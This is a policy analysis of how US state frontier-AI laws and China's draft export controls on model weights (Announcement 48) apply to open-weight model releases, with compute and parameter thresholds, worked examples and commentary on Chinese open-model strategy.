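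A large developer must also comply with its own framework, and it can be fined if it doesn't. A framework written for hosted models may include a promise to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. A company that copied that framework for an open model would break the promise by publishing the weights. It needs a separate plan for open releases, based on testing modified versions of the model before release.

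Publishing a model's weights weakens the duty to report incidents more than any other duty because, as under the EU's code, the developer may never learn of them. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to weights, or modification of them, that leads to death or injury. This hardly applies to a model that everyone may download and change. Developers would still have to report a catastrophe caused with a published model.

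The larger weakness of these laws is that they inform the public without giving anyone the power to stop a release. A developer may publish its transparency report on the same day as the model, so outsiders may find a serious flaw in its assessment only after the weights are public. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have addressed this better, because it applied before publication and covered what others might do to the model. It was also the rule most likely to make a cautious developer keep its weights private.

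The new laws are stricter than SB 1047 on one point. Like SB 1047, they exclude risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, which is a simple form of the marginal-risk test. SB 1047 would have excluded information available from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, and that source could have been a smaller AI model. The new laws exclude only information publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk because existing open-weight models give the same answers, and new model releases do not expand the information that the laws exclude.

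### An example with two firms

Suppose a US developer with $2 billion in revenue uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights in 2028. It must publish its framework, a transparency report and its risk summaries, and in Illinois it must also hire an auditor. Another firm then fine-tunes the model. The table shows three possible amounts of fine-tuning, with costs based on the speed and price assumed earlier for gpt-oss.

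| Fine-tuning by the second firm | Cost | Second firm's duties under SB 1047 | Second firm's duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | About $140 | None | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | About $14 million | None; the original developer must consider the derivative's risks | None |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | About $69 million | All the duties of a developer | None |

The fine-tuned model in the last case was trained with a total of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is still a frontier model. But California and New York count a firm as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly concludes that the New York law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. The EU's rule on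 modifiers would make the second firm a provider, because it used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

The Illinois wording is less clear. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, and computing power used in the original training counts toward that threshold. A court could read this as covering the second firm, but that reading would also cover someone who spent $140, which the legislature probably did not intend.

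Now suppose the second firm hosts its version as a service, and a customer uses it to attack a power company, causing $1.2 billion in damage. The second firm has the logs and can ban the customer, but it has no duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act to report the attack. The original developer probably does have that duty, since its release contributed to the harm, but it may know only what is in the news. The laws are also unclear about whether an incident with someone else's fine-tuned version "pertains" to one of the original developer's models. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies that host modified frontier models to report incidents too, since these companies still have the controls that the original developer gave up.

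The state laws do not protect the original developer if the victims sue it under ordinary negligence law. However, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, an obvious defence after a stranger has altered the model.

### Open-weight developers outside the laws

Many well-known open-weight models fall below the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the estimates given earlier, training Llama 3.1 405B took 38% of that amount, and DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b took about 3% each. Releasing such a model would trigger none of these duties, however much its developer earned. Outsiders cannot easily check whether newer models such as Kimi K3 exceed the threshold, because the formula requires the amount of training text and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has not disclosed its training data.

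The revenue threshold leaves out young companies. At the price assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it had many customers. The start-up would have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but would not need a framework, risk summaries or an audit. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. Although revenue is a sensible guide to which companies can afford to comply, it is a poor measure of danger, especially for developers who give their models away. The laws do count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group like Alibaba could not avoid the threshold by publishing through a small subsidiary.

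None of the three laws exempts developers for being foreign. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, and a downloaded copy running on a bank's computers in Manhattan could count as operating there. On that reading, a Chinese developer of a large enough model could have duties under the act without opening an office or selling anything in the state. But as with the EU's fines, a penalty would seriously threaten only developers with customers or assets in the United States. New York could not instead penalize an American company that only hosts the weights, since the law does not treat it as a developer.

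## China's draft export controls on model weights

Unlike an American state, the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. In October 2026 it proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of China's largest models, although developers who publish their weights openly might get the licence automatically. Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

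### Openness and security in Chinese policy

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next theme was awareness of risk, security and control. The phrase also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, where it referred to sharing software and research in general.

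China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Chinese rules cover services hosted in the country in detail, especially on censorship and monitoring, but they offer little control over copies of model weights abroad.

Webster gives several reasons why Beijing has nevertheless tolerated open release. Chinese developers lack the chips to train new models and serve all their users at once, so it helps if users run the models themselves. Free models also attract investors and staff, bring business to China's cloud companies and put pressure on American rivals' prices. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this tolerance, because dissidents would need expensive hardware and would still have to reach people through a closely watched internet. He finds it more plausible that officials would act in response to cyberattacks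 on Chinese interests.

Nine days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release.

### What Announcement 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the version revised in July 2025, which added battery technologies. Beijing has also revised the catalogue during disputes, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets.

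On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's technology export catalogue. They would prohibit exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Announcement 48 lists 23 of the technologies under AI, 12 under solar power and five under biomedicine (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI technologies (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

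The AI prohibitions mostly concern attacks and state secrets. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among the prohibited exports technology for generating malicious code that evades detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministries would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and of high-performance agents used in such systems. The restricted technologies include AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and the core technology of large models.

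That core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top 10 when the developer exports it.

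The ranking could measure overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of user requests, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that the draft does not name a ranking body, although existing rankings often disagree. A model could therefore qualify through a single narrow ranking.

Reports differ on whether a large model must also have been trained on "important data" to fall under the controls. China's cyberspace regulator defines this term broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says a model must meet both the data condition and the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which analysed the annex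 to the announcement, treat models trained on important data as a separate category. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the parameter threshold without a data condition.

The law firms are probably right, because the draft has exceptions that apply only to the data category. One covers models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used, if the developer also meets several safety conditions. If officials measured this in tokens, a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 could include about 15 billion tokens of important data. A developer that qualified for this exception would still need a licence if its model had 2 trillion parameters.

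**Interim registration.** The licensing rules are only a proposal, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price.

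ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration system. Registration gives the ministry data on what companies are exporting before it decides what to license. It is unclear whether uploading new weights to a public site requires registration. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

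### Why hosted access is mostly outside

The Commerce Ministry told journalists how it would treat different ways of reaching foreign users, and the Chinese technology site ITHome reproduced its answers. The table shows the proposed treatment of a model that would need an export licence.

| How people abroad get the model | Who holds the weights abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or web page | Nobody, if the servers are in China | Outside the controls |
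| In a lightweight version on their own device | The user, in reduced form | Outside the controls |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | The Chinese company | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As a new open-source release | Anyone who downloads it | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As a private copy for one foreign customer | The customer | Licence |
| From weights that are already public | Anyone who downloads them | Outside the controls |

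The ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and with hosted access the weights stay in China. Its draft is mostly about who can possess a model. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it issued a directive meant to control who could use two hosted Claude models.

But the draft's lenient treatment of open release does not fit that aim. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one bank in Malaysia, but it might get an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including that bank. The American Diffusion rule had the same odd result.

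The ministry said it wants to support open-source development, and that automatic licences would let such exports go ahead almost as soon as the developer files for them. But the developer would have to tell the government before publishing, while officials could still stop the release.

According to Akin, automatic licences may be available for restricted AI technologies. The draft offers none for prohibited ones, so a developer whose new model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology could not publish it. It is unclear whether that ban could apply to a general-purpose model that is good at building exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may consider what a system is designed and mainly used for, which would make a general-purpose model less likely to be banned.

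### The thresholds applied to three models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is well above the parameter limit, but it is probably far below the compute limit of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models released so far took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. K3's weights would be outside the controls because Moonshot published them in July. A successor of the same size would need a licence, and Moonshot would also need one to share any K3 training methods it has kept private with a foreign partner.

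Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max is also above 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba could sell hosted access to it without a licence, but the exclusion for public technology would protect only what the company has already published. Epoch's list of models above the limit also includes one called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By Alibaba's usual naming, this has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. The formula given earlier for training compute shows how much text it would take to reach the compute limit:

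10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens

That is 175 trillion tokens, almost 12 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Models that activate only a small part of their weights can therefore become very large while staying below the compute limit. The parameter limit matters much more than the compute limit for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and often build such models.

DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are already public, has 671 billion parameters, well below both limits. A new DeepSeek model of that size would need a licence only if it ranked in a global top 10. It might rank that high without being especially capable, because a cheap and popular model can rank highly by number of requests. ChinaTalk expects the next large models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters.

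### How developers could avoid the licence

A developer with an unpublished model above the limits has a reason to release it before the new catalogue takes effect, because the controls would not cover models that are already public by then. ChinaTalk suggests that companies may therefore rush their releases. If they do, the draft will have left less time to test the models that most need testing.

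The ranking test could also encourage developers to release weights sooner. As Akin and ChinaTalk describe the draft, it refers to a model's position in public evaluations at the time of export. A model has no public ranking yet if its developer uploads the weights on the day it is announced. If the developer first offers it as a hosted service, as Moonshot did with K3, it may enter a top 10 before the weights come out. A staged release could therefore bring a smaller model under the controls when an immediate release would not, though officials could close this gap by using confidential tests.

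Developers could also avoid the licence by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The number of parameters is a design choice, and ChinaTalk warns that developers could stay just below the limit. They could make up for the smaller size by training for longer, since the compute limit leaves them plenty of room. But longer training takes chips, which they have in limited supply, and a strong result might put the model in a top 10 anyway. In September, Alibaba announced that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so it does not seem to be planning for small models.

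A company is unlikely to avoid the controls by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The draft would also require an export licence for deals that put restricted Chinese technology under foreign control.

### Whether Beijing is closing open release

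In October, CNAS called the draft a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models (*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*). The best evidence for this reading is that the thresholds cover the largest models China has published, and more models will exceed them as models grow. An automatic licence is also less secure than having no licence requirement, because officials can later add conditions or stop granting it. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promised fast procedure would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

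*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. This reading fits the draft better than the view that Beijing wants to end open release. A government with that aim could have left out the automatic licences. Beijing also did not need a new catalogue to stop a particular company because, as Webster notes, it already had legal and informal ways to do so. The draft would turn that power into a regular procedure by requiring a filing before each large release.

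Chinese commentators also disagree about how much the draft changes. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call it a routine update and stress that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 treats it as far more important, describing the listed technologies as national assets that give China bargaining power comparable to American control over chips, but it also predicts that China will stay open. If Beijing wants bargaining power, it has a reason to keep the models available abroad, because a threat to withhold them works only on people who depend on them.

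### After the consultation

Just after the consultation closed, Bloomberg reported that Chinese developers were already releasing models with weaker cyberattack abilities. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates the Moonshot release to October. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

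It is hard to say how much of this the draft caused. Moonshot had probably done most of the work on its October model before the ministries published their proposal. Alibaba sells cloud services and had kept flagship models closed before, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. Developers also had other reasons to worry about cyberattacks. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Still, all these decisions fit the draft's rules, since a hosted flagship model needs no export licence and a model with weaker attack abilities is less likely to be prohibited.

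The reductions in attack ability could matter more for security than the licences, because a licence granted on filing removes nothing from a model. Infobae quotes Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, as saying that removing offensive material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well. But *Deep Ignorance* tested this method on biology, and it may work less well for hacking, which draws on general programming skill. Bloomberg also reported that the new models were better at defensive work such as finding flaws. Attackers can use that skill too, which is why the draft would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery.

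China's main economic planning body said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still described the draft export rules as a proposal.

### Countries that rely on Chinese models

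Many people outside China would be affected if Beijing stopped granting licences. On the routing service OpenRouter, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warned that this adoption could change which countries rely on each other for technology. It also urged governments to study how people actually use the models before acting. That is sensible, because traffic on one American service is a poor guide to what a ministry in Kenya or a bank in India has installed.

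Another Lawfare article compares the spread of open weights with the way Chinese companies built telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on one Chinese supplier, and it took years and a second Chinese supplier for the country to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is only partly right, because a network needs maintenance from its supplier and a downloaded model doesn't. Shivam similarly notes that the proposal does not by itself require Indian companies to give up Chinese models they already run.

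Those companies would lose access to successor models. If China published nothing comparable for a year, nobody else filled the gap and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the lag would grow from four to seven months to 16 to 19 months. That may be tolerable for translating documents, but it would be dangerous for defending a network against attackers with newer tools.

The draft would still let these companies use the newest Chinese models as hosted services, but they would depend on the provider, which open weights had let them avoid. Beijing would also gain control that it does not have over downloaded copies, because it could order Chinese providers to cut off foreign customers.

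China may not treat all countries alike. The Commerce Ministry promised easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. Official texts present help with AI as assistance to developing countries. However, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who is more explicit about the conditions attached to open weights as a "digital public good". A government that depends on Chinese models might therefore have to make political concessions to keep its access.

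The most obvious protection against Chinese export controls is to have more than one source of open models. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral AI of France, Sarvam of India and others to develop open models together. Governments can also keep copies of the weights they rely on, along with the software needed to run them. This costs little and protects them if Beijing later restricts models that are already public, but it doesn't give them access to future models.
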